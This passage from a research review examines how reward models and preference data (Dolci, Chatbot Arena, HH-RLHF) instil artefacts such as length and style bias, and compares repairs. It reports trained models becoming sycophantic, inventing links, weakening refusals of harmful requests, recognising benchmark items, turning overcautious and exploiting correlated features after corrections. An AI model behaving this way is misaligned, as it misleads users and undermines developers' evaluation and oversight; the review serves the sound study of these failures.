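Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to correct the reward models. They took training pairs in which neither response had a given feature and asked GPT-4o to add the feature to the rejected response. They added the altered pairs to the training data, along with some ordinary Chatbot Arena pairs, and fine-tuned the models again. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, while average RewardBench scores stayed about the same.

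Disagreement rose from 12.6 to 17.3 per cent for structure and from 40.6 to 44.4 per cent for sycophancy. The reward models had already rewarded structure about as much as people did and sycophancy slightly less, so training them to penalise both made them less accurate. The method works only if the developer already knows which way the reward model is wrong.

Removing a preference everywhere also causes errors where raters do have it. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Bu and colleagues examined two methods for reducing the influence of length. Both methods lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where raters favour the longer response. In the opening example, a reward model with no preference about length would predict an even split between longer and shorter answers to requests for advice, where longer answers win 70 per cent of the time.

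### Reward models trained on different datasets

The artefacts in a dataset should affect how a reward model performs on other data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained a reward model in the same way on each of 39 public datasets and mixtures, then on all of them together. The table shows some of the results. The first two columns of scores come from Frick and colleagues' tests, which use Chatbot Arena votes and automatically checked answers. RM-Bench varies style separately from correctness.

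| Training data | Arena votes matched | Correct answers found | RM-Bench | Average of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 64.4% | 61.8% | 71.8% | 68.8% |
| HelpSteer3 | 65.5% | 59.6% | 70.4% | 68.2% |
| HelpSteer2 | 61.5% | 55.9% | 66.3% | 63.6% |
| Chatbot Arena, 55,000-vote release | 67.1% | 64.0% | 55.6% | 62.5% |
| Chatbot Arena, 100,000-vote release | 69.4% | 60.3% | 58.4% | 61.7% |
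| Code-Preference-Pairs | 58.1% | 57.3% | 64.9% | 61.6% |
| HH-RLHF, harmlessness and red-team data | 41.9% | 49.2% | 56.3% | 44.8% |
| All datasets combined | 65.5% | 63.3% | 70.2% | 68.9% |

The two reward models trained on Arena data best predicted Arena votes, as one would expect if each dataset rewards its own setting. They did poorly on RM-Bench, perhaps because they relied on style. But style may be only part of the reason, because RM-Bench also includes safety questions. Movva and colleagues found that training on Arena votes makes reward models favour unsafe answers.

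Arena votes also contain a good deal of information about correctness. A reward model trained on the smaller release identified the correct answer 64.0 per cent of the time, more often than models trained on UltraFeedback or either HelpSteer dataset. Of the 39 datasets, only UltraInteract, which pairs correct solutions with incorrect ones, did better, at 64.4 per cent.

The HH-RLHF result is the clearest sign of a reward model carrying a pattern into another domain. The model matched only 41.9 per cent of the Arena votes, when chance would be about half, so it tended to favour the response that visitors rejected. Evasive or confused replies often won in the harmlessness data because the alternative was worse. The reward model probably learned to prefer such replies and kept preferring them when the request was harmless. The size of the effect depends on the test, since the harmlessness-only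 reward model that Siththaranjan and colleagues trained was at chance on Anthropic's own helpfulness comparisons.

*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) shows the same failure in an artificial task where the mistaken rule is known. The reward model must find the odd one out among five foods, four of which belong to one category. If every training example has four fruits and one other food, the rule "choose whatever isn't a fruit" is always right. But the rule can't pick out a dessert from four vegetables, because none of the five foods is a fruit. The reward model's accuracy in new categories was often close to the 20 per cent expected from guessing.

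Attempts to remove an artefact can carry over as well, as when newer reward models marked down correct mathematics solutions for being long.

Combining all the datasets gave an average of 68.9 per cent, slightly below the 69.4 per cent for the best single mixture, which Allen AI had built for a small OLMo 2 model. Adding more pairs evidently doesn't cancel out the artefacts. Liu and colleagues got much better results by checking labels. Checks by raters who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the starting model's average score from 71.0 to 71.4 per cent. Checks by raters who also had written guidance for each pair and could use search engines or have code run raised it to 74.2 per cent.

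The group then had language models check tens of millions of public pairs, using these human labels as a guide, and trained new reward models on the 26 million pairs that were kept. The new models improved most on the RM-Bench comparisons in which style favours the incorrect response. An earlier 27-billion-parameter Skywork model scored 42.1 per cent on these, worse than guessing, while the new 8-billion-parameter Llama version scored 86.5 per cent. Both generations of Skywork models are trained with the Bradley-Terry formula, so training with it does not make reliance on style unavoidable.

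### Preferences inherited from the base model

Some of a reward model's biases come from pretraining, before it is trained on any labels. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared ten reward models built on either Llama or Gemma. Each model scored words as possible answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

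Reward models built on Gemma tended to favour words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends", while those built on Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement and freedom. In earlier work by the same lead author, two reward models from one developer were trained on the same preference data, but the Gemma version ranked "Love" first and the Llama version ranked "Freedom" first.

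Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the probabilities that the Llama and Gemma models gave to these words before instruction training. They also trained reward models from both families with identical data and settings, and the difference persisted when they varied the source and amount of preference data. One-word answers are very unlike ordinary chatbot responses, so the experiment doesn't show how much the inherited values affect a comparison between two full answers.

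Reward models may also have inherited from their base models the preference for vague responses that Bharadwaj and colleagues couldn't trace to the labels. According to *RewardBench 2* (2025), reward models tend to favour responses from the language model they were built on. The training data also matters, since reward models trained on Tülu data favour Tülu's responses more than those trained on Skywork data do.

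## Whether trained policies learn the artefacts, and whether repairs work

A policy can turn a slight preference into a strong habit even when the reward model has copied the raters' preference exactly. The reason lies in how training balances high rewards against the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, use the standard formula for the policy that strikes this balance best:

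π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

Here π₀(y | x) is the probability that the starting model writes response y to prompt x, r(x, y) is the reward, and β is the strength of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) penalty. Training multiplies each response's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose a reward model scores responses 0.2 higher for containing bold text. Under the Bradley-Terry model, it would learn this gap if raters chose the bold version 55 per cent of the time. With a KL penalty coefficient of β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of bold text by exp(0.2 / 0.1), or about 7.4. If the starting model used bold text in 20 per cent of its responses, the odds rise from 0.25 to 1.85, and the rate rises to about 65 per cent. The rate would rise to only 23 per cent with β = 1, and to 93 per cent with β = 0.05.

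The example assumes that bold text earns the same bonus everywhere, that it is unrelated to anything else the reward model scores, and that training reaches the best policy. Rare features also stay fairly rare. With the same bonus and β = 0.1, a feature that appears in 1 per cent of responses before training appears in about 7 per cent afterwards.

Subtracting 0.2 from the score of every response with bold text would cancel the bonus and return the rate of bold text to 20 per cent. Subtracting 0.4, twice the correction needed, would lower the rate to about 3 per cent, producing a policy that avoids bold text.

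### Predicting what Dolci teaches

If policies learn the patterns in their training pairs, researchers should be able to predict how a policy will change before they train it. Bhalla and colleagues tried this with 259,842 pairs from Dolci. They first fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on Dolci's example answers, then used a sparse autoencoder to break the model's internal representations into features.

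Many of these features were too narrow to describe a behaviour, so the group clustered the ones that tended to occur together. Some clusters describe prompts, such as requests for fiction about taboo subjects. Others describe ways in which chosen responses differ from rejected ones. For each prompt cluster k and response cluster m, they calculated:

Δ(k, m) = average u(m) for pairs whose prompts best match k − average u(m) for all other pairs

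In this formula, u(m) is how much more strongly the chosen response shows m than the rejected one. Subtracting the average for other pairs removes differences found across the whole dataset, which might exist only because chosen responses are longer. The method can therefore distinguish labels that favour refusing dangerous requests from labels that favour refusing ordinary requests for advice. Movva and colleagues' features couldn't make that distinction because they described only the responses.

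A second method looks for patterns across the dataset. It groups pairs by the topics of their two responses, ignoring which response was chosen, and then checks whether the labels in each group favour a given feature. The researchers kept only effects that had the same direction in both halves of the data.

They then trained the model with DPO and compared how it responded to Dolci prompts before and after training. The dataset-wide predictions accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in how much different features changed (R² = 0.90), and the prompt-specific predictions accounted for 58 per cent (R² = 0.58). Many of the prompt clusters each made up only about 0.1 per cent of the data, or about 260 pairs, which may be too few to change a policy noticeably.

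This is strong evidence that policies learn what their preference pairs favour, including patterns nobody intended. It doesn't show whether they copy or magnify those patterns, since R² would be just as high if the policy exaggerated them all by the same factor. The test prompts also came from Dolci, so the predictions may be less accurate for other kinds of prompt.

### What models learned from Dolci

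The dataset-wide method found many pairs in which the labels favoured complying with an unsafe request, and DPO did make the model refuse fewer harmful requests. In one example, the model refused and redirected the user before DPO, but afterwards it largely followed the request and added disclaimers. Refusals weakened in the same way in two Olmo models and a 70-billion-parameter Llama. *Predictive data debugging*, the interpretability company Goodfire's account of its own project, reports that the Llama was trained on Tülu 3 data instead of Dolci. Its result is unsurprising, because Movva and colleagues had found that refusing lowers a response's win rate in the Tülu 3 mixture by 10 points.

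DPO also reduced refusals of harmless requests, including those that resemble harmful ones. The models seem to have become less inclined to refuse in general. A developer who measured only over-refusal would have counted this as an improvement and missed the loss of a safeguard.

The prompt-specific method found stranger habits. On speculative physics questions, the model became more likely to praise the user and adopt their framing instead of correcting it. It added more links to answers on sensitive subjects, such as recovering from a difficult experience at work, and nearly all the links the researchers inspected were invented. It also became better at naming the benchmark a test question came from, which could make its benchmark results less reliable.

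The fourth habit was writing questionable fan fiction. Ai2, the institute that built Dolci, describes one cluster of prompts about characters who relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the nearby fish. After preference training, Olmo was more willing to write such stories. Hardly anyone would write a safety test for this, which is a good reason to search the data as well as test the finished model.

### Repairs to training on Dolci

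Bhalla and colleagues compared four ways to stop a policy from learning an unwanted feature:

- Data filtering removes examples, or individual tokens, where the feature explains the label.
- Reward shaping subtracts a score for the feature from the reward.
- Inoculation prompting asks for the feature during training, so that the model can attribute it to the instruction, and drops the instruction afterwards.
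- Activation steering pushes the model's internal representations towards the feature during training, for the same reason.

The researchers first tested the repairs on habits they had planted by altering the data for 5 per cent of prompts. One altered dataset made the model mention goblins in half its answers to benchmark questions. The repairs generally reduced the planted habits a good deal, but removing tokens worked less well for diffuse traits such as cheerfulness than for mentions of goblins, which a few words are enough to identify.

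The real formatting patterns in Dolci were harder to separate. The researchers tried to suppress bold text, emojis, tables, em dashes and horizontal lines one at a time, then counted all five in the model's responses. Token filtering and reward shaping came closest to restoring their pre-DPO rates, usually with little loss of benchmark accuracy.

Suppressing bold text also reduced emojis. Some versions of the repairs detected bold text with a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal representations. The probe had apparently learned to detect decorated text in general, because heavily formatted responses tend to combine several kinds of decoration. Repairs that used sparse-autoencoder features were more selective but reduced their target less. The group suggests that the autoencoder had split bold text into several features, such as one for Markdown and another for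 LaTeX, so correcting one left the others in place.

A developer who wants plainer responses may welcome the removal of emojis as a side effect, but it would be a problem if tables also disappeared from answers that need them.

Reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without also increasing refusals of harmless ones. It worked on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Reward shaping can add an incentive to refuse, and the developer can adjust its strength, whereas filtering can only stop a model from learning to comply. Inoculation prompting gave no consistent improvement. Activation steering did poorly when applied to the chosen responses, possibly because the model learned to counteract it, but did better when applied to the rejected ones.

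The repairs mostly did not work on the four prompt-specific habits. All four habits declined on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant. These results should show the repairs at their best, because the researchers report the most effective method for each habit.

They attribute this to the other habits being connected to broader behaviour. The model already scored high on general tests of sycophancy before DPO, and Dolci contained few clear examples of sycophancy to correct outside the physics cluster. Penalising sycophancy more strongly only returned it to about its earlier level before accuracy began to fall. For fan fiction, they removed the pairs they could find with a text search, but DPO still made the model somewhat more willing to write it. The earlier fine-tuning data contained a much larger cluster of fan fiction, so other preference pairs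 about fiction may have strengthened what the model had already learned.

Invented links may be easier to remove because a web address is a distinct piece of text. They are also easier to measure. The researchers counted links but used a language model to rate flattery and fan fiction, and those ratings are noisier, which makes a real improvement harder to detect.

### The limits of filtering

Other attempts at filtering have had mixed results. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* describes how OLMo 2 7B learned during DPO to comply with some harmful requests it had previously refused. Researchers used a probe to find the pairs responsible, removed them and retrained the model, which significantly reduced the harmful behaviour.

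*Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reports less encouraging results. It tested several ways to identify the training documents behind a behaviour, including probes and language models as judges. For most behaviours, none worked better than removing documents at random. One target was the phrase "Your feelings are valid". Fewer than 0.2 per cent of documents contained both "valid" and either "feeling" or "concern", yet removing 10 per cent of the documents didn't make the model use the phrase any less.

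The likely explanation is that a model can infer a general style from examples that never show the specific behaviour. In these experiments, training on a narrow subset of the data reproduced most of the typical assistant behaviours. Filtering worked better on misaligned behaviour that the researchers had planted in otherwise harmless data, where identifiable examples caused the behaviour. The experiments mostly used ordinary fine-tuning, not preference pairs, but the fan-fiction result suggests that the same difficulty can affect DPO.

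### Moving optimisation from one bias to another

Reward correction has a different weakness, which Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution. They argue that when a developer stops rewarding one feature, the policy may exploit a correlated one.

They illustrate this with the experiment in which a length penalty made a small Llama more confident but less accurate on trivia. The penalty worked as follows:

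Corrected reward = original reward − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

They used three values of λ and trained four policies with each. The table gives the averages.

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average response, in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice questions correct (MMLU) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Open-ended trivia correct (TriviaQA) | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
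| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| How well confidence predicts correctness (AUROC) | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The length penalty shortened responses as intended, but it also reduced trivia accuracy. Accuracy fell only when the penalty was applied, so ordinary preference training wasn't the cause. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have missed the problem.

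Lamparth and colleagues suspect that the penalty discouraged hedging because hedging makes answers longer. Fein and colleagues found that reward models also tend to score hedged answers lower, so a short, confident answer is rewarded for both qualities.

This experiment shows the harm more clearly than the substitution. Between λ = 0 and λ = 8, the gap between average confidence and trivia accuracy grew from 24 to 43 percentage points. Falling accuracy accounts for 15 of those 19 points and rising confidence for 4. The group didn't test whether the policy was earning more reward through confidence. The four policies trained at λ = 8 also varied widely, with a 95 per cent interval for trivia accuracy of 29 to 52 per cent.

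The group also cites a 2025 study in which Miao and colleagues applied the same kind of penalty to other models. Those policies still deteriorated late in training, this time becoming overcautious in their refusals. Miao and colleagues gave examples of this change but didn't measure it against policies trained without the penalty.

A length penalty might also affect sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They used only posts in which Reddit users had blamed the poster. Responses that endorsed the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, so penalising length could favour them. In the training experiment, however, the penalty had no significant effect on how often the policy gave way when a user challenged its answer.

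### Why standard checks miss the problem

Most reward-model benchmarks use a fixed set of responses, but training depends on the responses the policy writes. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score based only on the fixed set can reliably distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the benchmark includes the true quality of every response.

Their proof uses a simplified case that is easy to follow. Suppose a reward model adds up three features, which might be length, confidence and quality. In the benchmark's responses, the three are uncorrelated, so removing length from the score seems to affect nothing else. In the starting model's own responses, length may be correlated with the other two. If each feature follows a bell curve with a variance of 1, removing the reward for length changes the average of another feature by:

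Change = −(its correlation with length) / β

Rewarding length also encouraged the features that accompany long responses. When that reward is removed, those features become weaker, and features that accompany short responses become stronger. The table shows four starting models with the same reward model and correction.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Confidence after the correction | Quality after the correction | Outcome |
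|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | Unchanged | Higher | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | Lower | Higher | Success with a side effect |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | Lower | Slightly lower | Substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | Unchanged | Lower | Overcorrection |

The benchmark results are identical in all four cases because only the starting model differs. Lamparth and colleagues count a change in either direction as substitution if quality does not improve. Confidence rose in the training experiment, as the formula would predict if the starting model's longer answers were less confident.

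Ranking accuracy also hides changes in the size of the scores, as it did with randomly flipped labels. Halving every score affects training as much as doubling β would.

The group found a similar gap between measurement and use when they re-tested two published corrections. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) estimates the average reward at each length and subtracts it from the scores. It improved 33 reward models by an average of 3.11 points on RewardBench. The other correction, from Fein and colleagues, removes a length direction from a reward model's internal representations. Fein and Lamparth worked on both that correction and the re-test, so the re-test of that method wasn't independent.

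Five reward models each had to choose the best of 64 responses to each prompt. On AlpacaEval, calibration cut the average absolute correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04 over all prompts together. Among responses to the same prompt, which are the ones the reward models choose between, the correlation rose slightly from 0.10 to 0.12. Three of the models switched from favouring longer responses to favouring shorter ones. On GSM8K mathematics problems, calibration had the opposite effect and left all five favouring longer solutions. Average accuracy there fell from 62.1 to 61.2 per cent, mostly because one model's accuracy dropped by 3.6 points.

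The correction from Fein and colleagues brought the correlation within AlpacaEval prompts closer to zero for all five reward models. For four of the models, the responses selected after the correction won slightly more than half of their comparisons, but for the Allen AI model they won only 46 per cent.

To detect such failures, Lamparth and colleagues recommend measuring features of policies' responses before and after a repair, including features the repair didn't target. They suggest checking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, with at least two starting models. None of the 30 published repairs they surveyed had all of this evidence. Five reduced quality in at least one setting, including the two they re-tested. Another twelve were reported to bring improvements, but without enough information to rule out substitution.

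### Length corrections when a prompt needs a long answer

A correction for length should ideally depend on the prompt. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which proposes its own correction, acknowledges that people often prefer detailed answers and sometimes ask for them. Zero correlation between length and reward may therefore be the wrong target.

*Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) compared three repairs on WebGPT. The first balances the training pairs for length, as Singhal and colleagues had done. The second splits the reward model into one part for length and one for everything else, then discards the length part. The third, Bu and colleagues' own, keeps the length part and learns from each prompt how much weight to give it.

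Lamparth and colleagues trained a policy with each corrected reward model and used GPT-4o to compare it with a baseline policy trained with the uncorrected one. The baseline policy averaged 261 tokens per response. The table uses the figures they report.

| Repair | Average response, in tokens | Corrected policy wins | Corrected policy loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced training pairs | 125 | 25% | 45% |
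| Length part discarded | 206 | 28% | 31% |
| Length part weighted by prompt | 228 | 37% | 28% |

Balancing the pairs made responses much shorter than the starting model's average of 198 tokens, and GPT-4o's ratings of them were clearly unfavourable. It also lowered the reward model's accuracy by 3.2 points. Balancing the pairs and discarding the length part both cause more failures on prompts that call for long answers, so someone who asks for a detailed holiday plan would probably get a poorer answer because other users had received long answers to simple questions.

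The prompt-dependent method did best while still shortening responses. But each result comes from a single training run with no margin of error reported, and GPT-4o's bias toward detail may have influenced its verdicts.

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, found a similar trade-off with other corrections. Their own method identifies neurons whose activity rises or falls with length, paragraphs, bold text, exclamation marks or words repeated from the prompt. It then holds those neurons at their median values so they can't respond to differences in presentation. These neurons make up less than 2 per cent of the reward model.

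They applied this and two length corrections to FsfairX, the reward model from Dong and colleagues, and used each version to label five responses per prompt for about 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts. They then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO on the resulting pairs. The first two columns of results show the reward model's accuracy on RM-Bench, and the last three show the trained policy's results on AlpacaEval 2.

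| Version of FsfairX | Style favours the correct response | Style favours the incorrect response | Win rate, adjusted for length | Ordinary win rate | Average response, in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 88.4% | 49.8% | 37.8% | 49.7% | 2,368 |
| Fixed length penalty | 82.4% | 59.6% | 44.0% | 46.9% | 1,881 |
| Post-hoc calibration | 59.6% | 80.1% | 43.1% | 47.1% | 1,929 |
| Neurons held at their medians | 89.0% | 49.0% | 39.5% | 51.2% | 2,345 |

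Calibration reversed the reward model's bias. The model had been far more accurate when style favoured the correct response, but after calibration it was far more accurate when style favoured the incorrect one. The fixed penalty changed the reward model less and gave the policy the best adjusted win rate, but both corrections lowered the ordinary win rate.

Shinoda and colleagues emphasise that their method improved both win rates. It did in this comparison, but responses became only 1 per cent shorter and the reward model relied on style as much as before. At least with this reward model, the method seems to have avoided the drop in win rate that a length correction can cause largely because it corrected very little.

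Good benchmark results after a correction don't rule out substitution either. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.53 between length and reward for a standard reward model trained on Skywork preference data. Of the methods it compared, policies trained with its corrected reward model had the highest average score on a set of reasoning and knowledge benchmarks. But Lamparth and colleagues' policy also kept its multiple-choice score, while giving a quarter fewer correct answers to open-ended questions.

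### New response pairs

A developer can add training pairs that separate quality from the unwanted feature, instead of correcting scores afterwards. Kim and colleagues trained a reward model on such pairs and used it to train a 3-billion-parameter policy. According to Lamparth and colleagues, the policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 19 to 37 per cent, and its responses became shorter. But the test of the reward model used only pairs in which the shorter response was better, so it couldn't show whether the correction had gone too far.

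*RRM* adds examples that target any artefact that doesn't depend on the prompt, and this also improved a trained policy. Lamparth and colleagues report that the policy's length-adjusted win rate rose from 33 to 52 per cent. But the reward model's accuracy on the reasoning part of RewardBench fell from 94.6 to 90.6 per cent, so even a broad correction may suit some domains better than others.

Pairs added to repair one artefact can also introduce another. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) describes an attempt to teach a model new facts using chosen responses that followed a short template and rejected responses that were long and free-form. Ordinary DPO taught the policy the template as well as the facts, and its answers averaged 15 words. Adding pairs designed to cancel the difference in style stopped this, but answers then averaged 200 words at the best point in training and 382 at the end. Between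 3 and 14 per cent of answers ran to more than 1,000 words. In these, the policy typically gave its answer near the beginning, then repeated an explanatory sentence until it reached the length limit.

An artefact can also grow from one round of training to the next, as bold text did under iterative DPO. In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025), two ways of penalising length during iterative DPO shortened responses only a little. Keeping the mix of preferred features constant between rounds shortened them more. Because this approach preserves the original data's preferences, it can prevent an artefact from growing but can't remove one already in that data.

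### Choosing between repairs

Relabelling and filtering have different effects. Suppose raters chose the response that complied over one that refused in 700 of 1,000 pairs. Removing all 1,000 pairs would leave the reward model with no evidence about which to prefer. Reversing the labels on 400 of the 700 would make refusals win 700 to 300. Relabelling is therefore the stronger option when a developer wants the opposite of what raters chose, as with Arena's votes for unsafe answers. Movva and colleagues showed that relabelling can repair a reward model's safety judgements, but they didn't test a policy trained with that reward model.

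Filtering is safer when the developer wants to stop the policy from learning a behaviour but has no basis for teaching the opposite. It has worked best when the behaviour comes from a small set of identifiable examples. Removing a few preference pairs is unlikely to be enough when the behaviour also appears in earlier training data or follows from a general style.

Reward correction can change broad habits, and the developer can choose its strength. It has the best record on refusals in models trained on Dolci, but length corrections have repeatedly gone too far or caused problems elsewhere. New pairs are most useful when the feature and quality always appear together in the original responses, as when every commented program in a dataset is also the one that works. Adding working programs without comments and broken programs with them would push the reward model towards scoring the code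 itself.

All of these methods still require someone to decide what a response should look like in each domain. A rule that shortens answers to factual lookups may make advice worse, and one that reduces over-refusal may weaken refusals of harmful requests. Of the length corrections above, only the one from Bu and colleagues learns a different weight for each prompt. Testing it separately on advice, factual lookups and mathematics, and measuring confidence and accuracy in the policy's own answers, would show whether it has learned where length helps.
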